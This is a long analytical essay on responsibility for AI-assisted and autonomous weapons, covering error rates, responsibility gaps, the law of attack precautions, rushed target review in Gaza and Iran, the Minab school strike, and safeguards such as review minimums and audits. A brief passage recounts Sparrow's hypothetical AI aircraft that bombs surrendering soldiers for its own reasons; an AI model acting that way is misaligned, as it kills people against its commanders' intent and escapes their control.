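Over a long campaign she can be nearly certain that the system will kill somebody by mistake, though she can't say who or when. That is enough to make her answerable. If a dead pilot's family ask why the system was on, she can't reply that nobody could have expected such a death.

She may still be able to justify activating the system. Suppose each correct interception saves one life on average, and each mistake kills four people. If the system makes one mistake in 500 engagements, it saves 499 people and kills four. If her crew would make five mistakes in 500 when deciding by hand, they would kill 20. She then has good reason to activate the system, and she isn't to blame for the four deaths just because she expected some.

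This would change if she could foresee a particular death, mainly because she would then have another option. If she saw the helicopter on her screen and could hold fire for two minutes at little risk, the system's good record would not excuse letting it shoot. If she knows only the error rate, she has reason only to take general precautions, such as limiting where and how long the system operates, or leaving it off.

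It also matters which error rate she knows. Suppose that 450 of the 500 test engagements took place at night with no mistakes, and 50 took place by day with one. By day, the system is wrong once in 50 engagements, which is twice the crew's error rate if the crew does equally well at any hour. She should use the system at night and let the crew decide by day. A commander who knew only the average and never asked when the mistakes happened could be negligent, even if she quoted the figure correctly.

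### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), would not accept that an error rate settles the matter. He argues that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its user by describing what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning in use no longer behaves as any manual describes. He imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive for half an hour, at great financial cost. Nobody, including the manufacturer, could have predicted this. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do, and that society can't realistically do without them. In a footnote he dismisses statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will.

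Responsibility does not seem to require a guarantee. Americans report well over 100 million drives under the influence of alcohol in a typical year, and crashes involving drunk drivers kill roughly 10,000 people. That is about one death in 10,000 drives, far less than one in 500, yet nobody thinks the low rate excuses Dan. Matthias's argument is stronger for a system that changes so much in use that its old error rate is a poor guide to its next engagement. It hardly applies to software that engineers have tested and then left unchanged.

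Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, for reasons of its own, and asks whom we could fairly hold responsible:

- *The programmers* may have warned buyers of the risk, and they can't control what an autonomous machine learns to do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
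- *The commander* accepted a risk, like an artillery officer whose shells may land off target. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices.
- *The machine* can't be responsible unless we can punish it, and punishment requires that it can suffer.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but aren't mature enough to take the blame. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He therefore concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

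He limits this conclusion to machines much more independent than the ship's defence, and says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. But he expects combat to become too fast for people to take part in some decisions, and he sees a similar problem when a pilot relies on an AI's label to decide whom to shoot.

### Whether commanders close the gap

One reply is that the commander was responsible all along. Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption, in arguments like Sparrow's, that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Wood (2024) says that someone will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and its consequences. Control alone isn't enough, though. A commander who could have left the system off controlled whether the helicopter crew died, but to be responsible for their deaths, she also needed some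 reason to expect a danger of that kind.

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that commanders remain answerable however fast their machines act. He writes that responsibility "shifts upstream" to earlier orders, limits and authorisations as people lose the ability to step in during an attack. He compares these commanders to the captain of an American warship, who is responsible for a collision even if she was asleep. The navy relieves her of command because her job was to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

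The example supports answerability better than it supports blame. A captain who trained her crew well may lose her command over one sailor's mistake, and we might think the rule useful even though she did nothing wrong. Filler's account of what commanders need to know better justifies blaming them. He says a commander who can't explain when a system is reliable hasn't earned the authority to let it kill. If she activates it anyway, her ignorance doesn't excuse her, because it was a reason to leave the system off.

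Filler also separates *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability. A log might show that the ship's system classified the helicopter as a drone at 19:40:02 and fired two seconds later, but it can't show whether six hours was a reasonable duration or make anyone answer for that choice. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) makes a similar point by listing several gaps, including one where we can't fairly blame anyone, one where nobody can explain a decision, and one where nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. A good log helps explain the decision but may not close the other gaps.

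Armies can also close the gap by blaming the wrong person. The same work uses Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who is blamed for a whole system's failure because she was closest to it. A lieutenant with twenty seconds per target could easily be blamed this way.

### Responsibility divided among several people

Another reply is that several people share the responsibility. Suppose three officers vote on whether a building is a military target and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. The strike goes ahead if a majority says yes to each question.

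| | Military target? | Acceptable harm? | Would approve the strike alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The strike goes ahead although two of the three officers thought it was wrong. If the harm turns out to be excessive, A and C should answer for misjudging it, and C isn't excused by having opposed the strike for another reason. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees that, in decisions of roughly this kind, a procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmentation only if one person decides alone. Responsibility is fragmented when different people answer for different parts of the outcome. An army that wants several people to check each strike may therefore have to accept some fragmentation. That seems tolerable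 as long as everyone knows which part they answer for.

Sometimes the fault lies in a practice that nobody chose. One officer sets a target of 50 strikes a day, another cuts the staff, a third adds a form, and analysts end up with twenty seconds to review each strike. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that machines aren't yet moral agents but that formal organisations, including states, can be. If she is right, we can blame the army itself, as well as any individuals who should have noticed, for failing to see what its procedures had become.

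### When there is nobody to blame

A responsibility gap might also be harmless. If a well-tested system with sensible settings makes one mistake in 500, and the crew it replaced made five, then perhaps nobody did anything wrong when it causes a death, and the death was an accident. Matthias notes that societies often share the cost of accidents through taxes and insurance without blaming anyone. Sparrow also accepts that war includes accidents, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

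The dead person's family still have a claim to an explanation and perhaps to compensation, and a state can provide both without finding a culprit. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that under international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. It adds that a government could have all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and still tell its citizens nothing.

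Calling a responsibility gap harmless is reasonable only after someone has checked the earlier decisions. If commanders knew that every machine error would count as an accident, they would have less reason to test the machine or limit its use.

Sparrow argues that a gap shows the weapon should never have been deployed. This partly undermines the claim that there is a gap. If the system's behaviour was predictable enough to give an error rate, the commander could foresee the kind of harm it would cause. If it was too unpredictable for that, whoever deployed it acted recklessly and is to blame for doing so. A gap remains when careful people test a system thoroughly and use it within the tested conditions, but it fails in a way that none of them had reason to expect. Such failures happen, but they are a small share of the harms that machines cause faster than people can react.

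We can also trace responsibility too far back. Maurer says machines act so fast that we need to discuss accountability "much earlier in time", but he wonders whether this is like blaming a child's accidental shooting on the professor whose textbook the gun's designer had studied. The test used for the officer's settings helps here, because the parent who left the gun within reach had good reason to lock it away, whereas the professor couldn't have expected a different textbook to prevent the shooting.

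### How the law judges hurried decisions

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but much of this also binds states as customary law. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said it understood "feasible" to mean practically possible in all the circumstances at the time. An officer who has seven seconds to decide therefore doesn't break this rule by leaving out a check that takes a minute.

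Courts also judge attackers by what they could have known at the time. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, a UN tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Lawyers call this the *reasonable commander* standard. An American tribunal at Nuremberg was more lenient in 1948, when it judged the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him could have led him to honestly believe that the destruction was necessary.

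The reasonable commander standard thus resembles the foreseeability view. A commander can be at fault for harm he didn't foresee, but only if he had a fair chance to foresee it. "Reasonable use of the available information" also covers what information he asked for beforehand. If the officer could have obtained a map of helipads with one call at 14:00, she can't defend her settings by saying she had no time to make the call at 19:40.

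*Command responsibility* in the legal sense is narrower than Filler's moral claim. Article 86 of the protocol makes superiors answerable for their subordinates' breaches if they knew, or should have known from the information they had, what was happening and didn't do what they feasibly could to stop it. A missile system isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adds that a commander may have no warning before a system acting at machine speed does harm. Prosecutors would often do better to examine the commander's own decision to activate the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to states' even earlier duty to review whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it.

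### Emergencies that people create themselves

American tort law, which governs when people must pay for harm they cause, has a more explicit rule about hurry. Under the *sudden-emergency rule*, a court takes into account that a person had to react quickly to an unexpected danger. In a New York case from 1941, an armed robber got into a taxi, and the driver jumped out while it was moving. The taxi rolled onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court found that the driver hadn't been negligent, because he couldn't be expected to judge calmly while he was being threatened with a gun.

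The rule doesn't protect people whose own wrongful conduct produced the emergency. A motorist who speeds around a bend and finds a child in the road is still liable for speeding, even if he swerves as well as anyone could. Tort law mostly doesn't apply to combat, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests a fair way to treat time pressure that earlier decisions created. An analyst who has twenty seconds to judge a warehouse can plead that she had no time, but the colonel who set that limit can't, because he had weeks to think about it.

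The analogy also shows that we need to ask why someone created the hurry, as well as who did. An admiral who sends a ship close to a hostile coast to rescue refugees may leave her captain only seconds to decide. If the rescue was worth the risk, she did nothing wrong in creating the emergency, though she should have prepared him for it. The colonel needs a similar justification. Wanting more strikes per day is a poor one if the extra strikes were on buildings that would still have been there the next morning.

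Article 57 arguably leads to the same result. It leaves open whether an attacker may treat a self-imposed deadline as making a check impossible. But it applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who carry them out, and a twenty-minute check on a warehouse is feasible for an army even when the analyst has no time for it. If a self-imposed deadline could make a precaution infeasible, a commander could escape any duty to check by allowing less time.

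The analyst also bears some blame. An emergency has to be unexpected for the rule to apply, and after a month she knows that tomorrow's targets will also get twenty seconds each. She can't change the limit while a target is on her screen, but she can report after her shift that it is too short to see who is inside the buildings. If she does so and the colonel keeps the limit, he can no longer say that he didn't know about the problem.

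## Approving targets in large numbers: Gaza and Iran

Israeli intelligence officers have described spending about twenty seconds, the same time the invented analyst had, on each person whom software had marked for attack in Gaza. In the war on Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. Few of these targets posed an immediate threat, as an incoming missile does, so most of the hurry was induced by organisations that could produce targets faster than people could check them.

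### How a queue shortens the check

Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour to two analysts, and a proper check takes one analyst ten minutes. Together they finish 12 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, they have checked 96 of the 480 proposals. The unit can leave the other 384 alone, bring in eight more analysts, or cut the check to two minutes.

It is often reasonable to leave alone the proposed targets that analysts have no time to check, because nobody has to attack a building just because software proposed it. But if a commander sets a daily quota, the backlog looks like the analysts' failure, and the easiest way to clear it is to spend less time checking each target.

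Analysts who need to save time will probably drop the slowest steps first, such as calling someone who knows the street or comparing a new satellite picture with an old one, but those are the steps that bring in facts the software didn't have. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes another check that is easy to lose. In British targeting, a legal adviser judges whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser judges whether it is a good idea. No fixed rule settles the second question, so it is hard to answer in two minutes.

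When a shorter check misses an error, the error is discovered only if somebody investigates the strike afterwards, so a unit that doesn't investigate may conclude that the shorter check works just as well as a longer one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks this is the biggest risk. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes him as saying that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

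### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, she approves 100(1 − *d*) wrong targets. The table assumes that she never rejects a correct target.

| Share of errors caught (*d*) | Wrong targets passed | Wrong share of all approved targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
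| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 0% | 100 | 10% |

A higher volume of candidate targets adds errors and leaves less time to catch each one. Suppose a reviewer has 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, and 10% of the candidates are errors. With 100 candidates, she can spend 200 seconds on each. If she catches 80% of the ten errors, she approves two. With 1,000 candidates, she has 20 seconds for each. If she then catches only 20% of the 100 errors, she approves 80, which is forty times as many mistakes from ten times as many candidates. The two catch rates are invented, but mistakes will grow more than tenfold whenever less time means a lower *d*.

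More accurate software helps, but less than one might expect, because people can miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for an object in cluttered pictures. People missed it 16% of the time when one picture in ten contained it, and 30% of the time when one in a hundred did. If target reviewers behave similarly, cutting the software's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the mistakes they approve from 16 per thousand targets reviewed to three, rather than to the 1.6 we would see if they still missed 16% of errors.

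### Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who writes for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His article *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with these systems.

According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army approved it for general use. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mostly to check the target was a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men. One officer said he had added nothing "apart from being a stamp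 of approval".

This check can catch an error only when Lavender has mistaken a woman for a fighter. It would not stop a strike on a policeman, a fighter's brother, or a man who had been given a fighter's old phone. For those errors, *d* is close to zero. Another minute with the same information might not raise it much, because the officer would need to know who was using the phone.

The 10% error rate is also less firm than it looks, because it depends on whom the army counts as a militant and how high a rating someone needs before Lavender marks him. Officers told Abraham that superiors pressed them for more targets. Lowering the threshold produces more targets, presumably with more mistakes among them. If 10% held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. People nearby were at risk even when the label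 was correct, since two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule that analysts must verify each target is compatible with officers spending 20 seconds on it. Six anonymous people can't show how common such short reviews were across the army, but they described them in similar terms, and the army has published no review times that contradict them.

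### Gospel

The other system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures rather than people. The best-known figure about it comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army. In a 2023 interview, before the war, he said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, that the machine produced 100 a day once it was running in the fighting of May 2021, and that the army attacked half of those.

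At that pace, a full year would produce 730 times as many targets as before. But Kochavi was comparing ordinary years with 11 days of fighting, when any army searches harder for targets. His figure also doesn't measure accuracy. Nobody has published an error rate or a review time for Gospel, and Lavender's figures don't apply to it.

The army has said that Gospel only makes recommendations to an analyst, and that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. A complete match could mean that the software is excellent, but it could equally mean that automation bias leads the analyst to accept every recommendation. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the analyst to identify the target before seeing the recommendation.

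### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent thinking about each target.

Many people can review targets at once. If 20 teams had shared 1,000 targets evenly and worked around the clock, each team would have had 29 minutes per target. A hundred teams would have had almost two and a half hours. The attackers also chose the date, so planners could have started on the first day's targets months earlier. The average is compatible with careful review and with almost none. Neither government has published the number of hours people spent on review, which we would need to tell which it was. Steven Feldstein, a former American official who studies the technology, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly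 small" window to review intelligence, but he gave no figure.

Besides proposing targets, Maven merged radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, found the unit best placed to attack, and suggested routes and munitions, according to a Pentagon official cited in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven let staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. Much of the time saved may come from work that involves no moral judgement, such as copying coordinates between programs. The danger is that analysts may miss things they sometimes noticed when they spent hours on a target.

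After a month, 13,000 targets had been struck, or about 400 a day after the first day. By July the head of U.S. Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. The war offers little support for the argument that hitting more targets per day saves lives by bringing peace sooner, although it might have lasted even longer with fewer strikes.

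### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168.

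Press reports offer several explanations, most of them from unnamed officials. One is outdated intelligence. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, says the military's preliminary finding was that Central Command took the coordinates from an old entry in a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The entry placed the school inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade. Semafor, whose sources blamed people rather than AI, adds that satellite pictures showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures had little reason to doubt the target.

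*Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), an article in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, reports another explanation, that senior commanders knowingly ignored alerts in key databases that the intelligence was out of date. Its headline also lists haste and cuts to the team that protects civilians as causes. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

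The third explanation is overreliance on AI. Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this report, but its headline mentions only AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

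These explanations can all be true. The old record caused the error, the warnings gave people a chance to catch it, and reliance on software may be why nobody did. But they have different implications for how useful more time would have been.

| Explanation | Would more time for the final reviewer have helped? |
| --- | --- |
| Outdated intelligence | Only if she had used it to look at newer pictures or a public map |
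| Ignored warnings | Probably not, if commanders had read the warnings and approved the strike anyway |
| Reliance on AI with too few staff | Yes, if she had used it for the analysis that people used to do |

The school was a fixed site and the wall had stood for about ten years, so there was ample time to correct the record before the war. That matters much more than how much time anyone had on the morning of the attack.

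The role of AI is the least certain part of the story. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That is a good reason to check Maven's work, but it doesn't explain Minab, where the reported error was in a database and would also have misled a person reading the entry. Software might even have prevented the strike. The Decoder describes a proposal for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with conflicts flagged for a person to review.

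### Who has investigated Minab

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, reports that the experts considered the school building the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The people who aimed at the building may not have known it was a school, but the mission said they should have. It described the school as clearly identifiable and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

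On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike partly supports their view. If the reports are right, people approved the strike, but their approval did not correct the old record.

The Pentagon had not published its own findings by 26 November, when O'Connor was writing. Crust News cites an October Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Secretary Hegseth were holding it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Until the findings are published, we can't say whether the main fault lay with the people who kept the database, the commanders who reportedly overrode the warnings, or the officials who cut the staff. The delay is itself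 a failure of answerability, because the families have asked for reasons and received none.

### The reviewer who is bound to make a mistake

Some errors get through even when everyone does their job well. In *The Fallibility Paradox* (2019), the philosopher Chandra Sripada imagines someone who performs a demanding task over a long series of trials. She is deeply committed to doing it well and is extremely reliable. On every trial she has the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, which is the control that Fischer and Ravizza say responsibility requires. But she is human, so over a long enough series she is almost certain to slip at least once, like the air-defence system that makes one mistake in 500 engagements.

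Sripada argues that theories like Fischer and Ravizza's must hold a person responsible for her rare errors, because she had the relevant capacity each time, even though she could not have avoided every error. He finds it very hard to accept that she is responsible, and thinks none of the replies he considers solves the problem.

A defender could say that Sripada's agent was able to avoid each error, even though she couldn't avoid all of them. A goalkeeper who can save any one of 100 penalties may be unable to save all 100, and we don't usually say he had nothing to do with the one he lets in. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the agent was already doing her best on the trial where she slipped, and it's unclear what else she should have done.

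It seems better to separate responsibility from blame. She is responsible for the slip, and she may owe the victims an explanation and an apology. But the slip shows no lack of care, so blaming her would be unfair. This is compatible with Fischer and Ravizza's theory, since they describe the control that blame requires but don't claim that everyone who has it deserves blame.

A real reviewer may be less careful than Sripada's agent, so we need some way to tell unavoidable errors from careless ones. Suppose careful colleagues, working under the same conditions, miss 20 of every 100 wrong targets, and one reviewer misses 60. She is to blame for her carelessness, which accounts for about 40 of her 60 errors. We may never know which 40, so we can blame her for how she worked but may not be able to say that a particular family died because of it. If the officer who called himself a stamp of approval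 had stopped trying to catch mistakes, he is in a worse moral position than Sripada's agent.

Any blame for the other 20 errors belongs mainly to the colonel who decided how many reviews to order. If he orders 1,000 instead of 500, he makes none of these errors himself, but he doubles the expected number of unavoidable mistakes, and more than doubles it if he also halves the time for each review. He can roughly foresee this and, unlike the reviewer, he can change it.

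The colonel isn't automatically to blame, because long series of decisions are sometimes justified. Hospitals ask radiologists to read thousands of scans a year, knowing that they will miss some tumours, because patients would be worse off if nobody read the scans. The colonel needs a similar argument for the extra strikes. That argument could be good if the targets were rocket launchers about to fire. It would be much harder to make for low-ranking fighters at home with their families, and their being on a list produced by software isn't by itself a reason to attack them all.

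### Systematic killing

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz raise an objection that would apply even if the lists contained no errors. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), they argue that systematic, unemotional killing encourages people to devalue those they target and erodes the moral agency of those who kill. Some people defend autonomous weapons as morally better than soldiers because machines don't act out of fear or rage. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was systematic and unemotional.

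They were writing about autonomous weapons, but much of the argument also applies to software that only recommends targets. An officer who approves dozens of deaths a day, spending 20 seconds on each, has little chance to think of any of them as a person. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Kelman listed routine among the conditions that weaken people's restraint against violence, because people following a routine have few moments when a moral question comes up.

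The history doesn't show that dispassion is worse than passion. American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968 partly out of revenge, and a calmer unit might have spared them. The claim about moral agency also needs better evidence. In the experiment with Belgian cadets, advice from AI made participants feel only slightly less responsible, although an hour in a laboratory can't show what months of approving real strikes would do.

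Another reply is that wars without AI produced the same errors and routines. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby, but had worked out its location from old maps. The databases that should have protected the embassy still listed the address it had left three years earlier. An intelligence officer doubted the target beforehand, but the strike went ahead. The American-backed Phoenix programme in South Vietnam also had quotas. In 1969 it aimed to kill, capture or win over 1,800 members of the Viet Cong's political organisation every month.

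This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI created these problems, but a weaker one to Renic and Schwarz, who draw on the history of systematic killing to argue that the new weapons reproduce old moral problems and sometimes make them worse. Lewis takes a similar view of errors. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he told O'Connor that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

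Preparing targets faster can lead to more mistaken strikes even if the error rate stays the same. If one entry in 200 in a target database is wrong, a staff that can prepare only 50 targets before a war will hit a wrong one about once in every four wars. A staff that can prepare 1,000 will hit about five in each war, unless someone corrects the database or checks the targets better. The software could work perfectly in every case, so Palantir may be right that Maven was not at fault at Minab, even if the pace Maven makes possible leads to more strikes like it.

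## Ways to put time for judgement back, and their costs

When software saves time, an army can spend that time judging each target. It can also do some of the judging before the battle. The right remedy depends on why time is short. Nobody can give a ship's officer more than seven seconds against a fast missile, so she has to do most of her thinking earlier. The analyst who has twenty seconds for a warehouse mainly needs a longer deadline.

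### Deciding before the attack

When the shortage of time can't be removed, commanders can limit beforehand what a weapon may do. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the United Nations' group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, lists four things to limit: the types of targets, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own.

Limits on area and duration keep the weapon in a situation that its commander has considered. A limit on target types helps her expectations stay true for longer. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus may be a lawful target at 14:00 and full of schoolchildren at 15:00, whereas a tank remains a military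 object. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It also wants to ban weapons that target people, partly because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. A tank's crew can surrender too, so restricting weapons to military objects reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

A cap on the number of attacks does little about occasional random errors, but it can stop a fault that repeats. If a software update makes a ship's defence treat every civilian drone as hostile, a cap of five stops it after five shots, and somebody has to check it before it can fire again. If 30 hostile drones arrive together, though, the same cap could let them sink the ship, so the officer needs a way to renew it within a second or two.

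All these limits let some real attackers through, and whoever sets them is responsible for what happens within them. The limits also can't settle every dilemma in advance, but crews can rehearse some of those that remain, such as what to do if an ambulance stops beside a rocket launcher. Discussing 20 such cases for half an hour each takes ten hours, and the crew may later recognise one of them in seconds. But a real case may only look like a rehearsed one. Trainers can reduce this risk by changing one detail at a time and asking whether the answer should change.

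### What thirty minutes per target would cost

When an organisation causes the shortage of time, it can set a minimum review time. Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours per shift.

| Policy | Attention needed per day | Reviewers on duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds for each target | 33 minutes | 1 |
| 2 minutes to sort all 100, then 30 minutes each for the 20 most important | 13 hours 20 minutes | 3 |
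| 30 minutes for each target | 50 hours | 9 |
| 30 minutes for each target from two people working separately | 100 hours | 17 |

The unit needs 13 people to keep nine reviewers on duty every day if each works five days a week. If each costs $150,000 a year, the total is just under $2 million, roughly the price of one Tomahawk missile. Money is therefore a poor reason for allowing only 20 seconds. A shortage of skilled people is a better reason, because an army can't train analysts who know a region in the first week of a war.

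Sorting the targets first takes much less of the reviewers' time, but 80 targets have to wait. If 90% of the proposals are correct, about 72 real targets go unattacked that day. Reviewers must also use the two-minute look only to set targets aside. If they are allowed to approve a strike after two minutes, a busy unit will probably start to treat the sorting as the review.

A minimum review time doesn't ensure good judgement, because a reviewer might open a file, wait for the timer and click "approve", or study the same misleading picture for half an hour. The rule works better if reviewers must also complete specific tasks, such as finding a newer image, asking someone who knows the street, and writing down what the building appears to be before seeing the software's label.

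### Caps, pauses and refusals

A cap of 12 approvals per six-hour shift allows half an hour for each. On its own, the cap is easy to get around, since a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can use all 12 approvals in four minutes. It still has an advantage over a quota, because rejecting a target saves an approval for a better one instead of putting the reviewer further behind.

Reviewers also need protection when they reject a recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the software can expect personal blame if the decision turns out badly, while one who accepts a harmful recommendation can blame the AI. An extra half-hour may not help a reviewer whose career is safer if she agrees with the software.

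Another option is to pause only when the software reports low confidence. Say 10 of the 100 proposals are wrong, and the software marks 20 as doubtful, including six of the wrong ones. Reviewing each of those 20 for 30 minutes takes ten hours instead of the 50 needed for all 100, but the other four wrong proposals get only a quick look. Those four may be the most dangerous, because the software rates them with high confidence. An out-of-date database entry, like the one reportedly behind the Minab strike, does not necessarily lower that confidence. Pauses should therefore also depend on other warning signs, such as an old record or a conflicting public map.

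Supervisors will still run out of time to judge some proposals, so it matters what the system does by default. If a supervisor receives 100 proposals and can judge only 40, the other 60 targets are left alone if the system needs her approval, but attacked if it goes ahead unless she vetoes. Holding fire is clearly the better default for warehouses, but it would let incoming missiles hit a ship, so a navy may reasonably make firing the default in that case, within strict limits. An enemy who learns that a force holds fire when it is unsure can also create confusion on purpose, for example by flooding the force's sensors with decoys.

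### Checking afterwards

Later review works for both kinds of time scarcity, because even a decision that took four seconds can get a week of study afterwards.

Investigators have to review a large enough sample of strikes to find mistakes. If 5% of a unit's strikes hit the wrong target, investigators who pick ten strikes at random have a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. With 100 strikes, the chance falls to 0.6%. This assumes they can recognise a mistake when they see one, which may require talking to people on the ground.

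A unit can also test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their queue, as some airports do by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. If a reviewer catches four of 20, the unit learns that its check is weak before a real error kills someone. The software must keep these false targets from reaching a pilot.

Investigations also need to be quick. At 400 strikes a day, roughly the pace in Iran after the first day, a fault that affects one strike in 200 causes two mistakes a day. It will have caused 14 mistakes if investigators take a week to find it, and about 360 if they take six months.

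Finding the fault changes little unless somebody can suspend the system. That person should probably not be the commander whose results depend on the system. A force could also agree beforehand to suspend it if, for example, more than three strikes in a sample of 100 were wrong. A drawback of suspension is that crews may do worse by hand, especially if they are out of practice.

### Human control or human command

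*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people have enough understanding, time and power to control a weapon's effects, rather than only giving formal approval. The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, mainly for autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision-support systems. They say people must be able to check whether the software is right, form a considered judgement about its advice, estimate what an attack would do, and reject the advice. They propose three measures: designing systems around human limits, including by slowing down high-stakes decisions; making clear who is responsible for what; and training operators in "reflective skepticism" as well as in how to use the software.

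This would help the analyst a great deal, since her superiors could give her everything on the list. It fits the ship's officer less well. Nobody can form a considered judgement about a new report in seven seconds, so a strict reading of the demand would rule out software that advises her, even if she would do worse without it. A looser reading would count the thinking she did before the attack, but the demand would then no longer be about the moment of decision.

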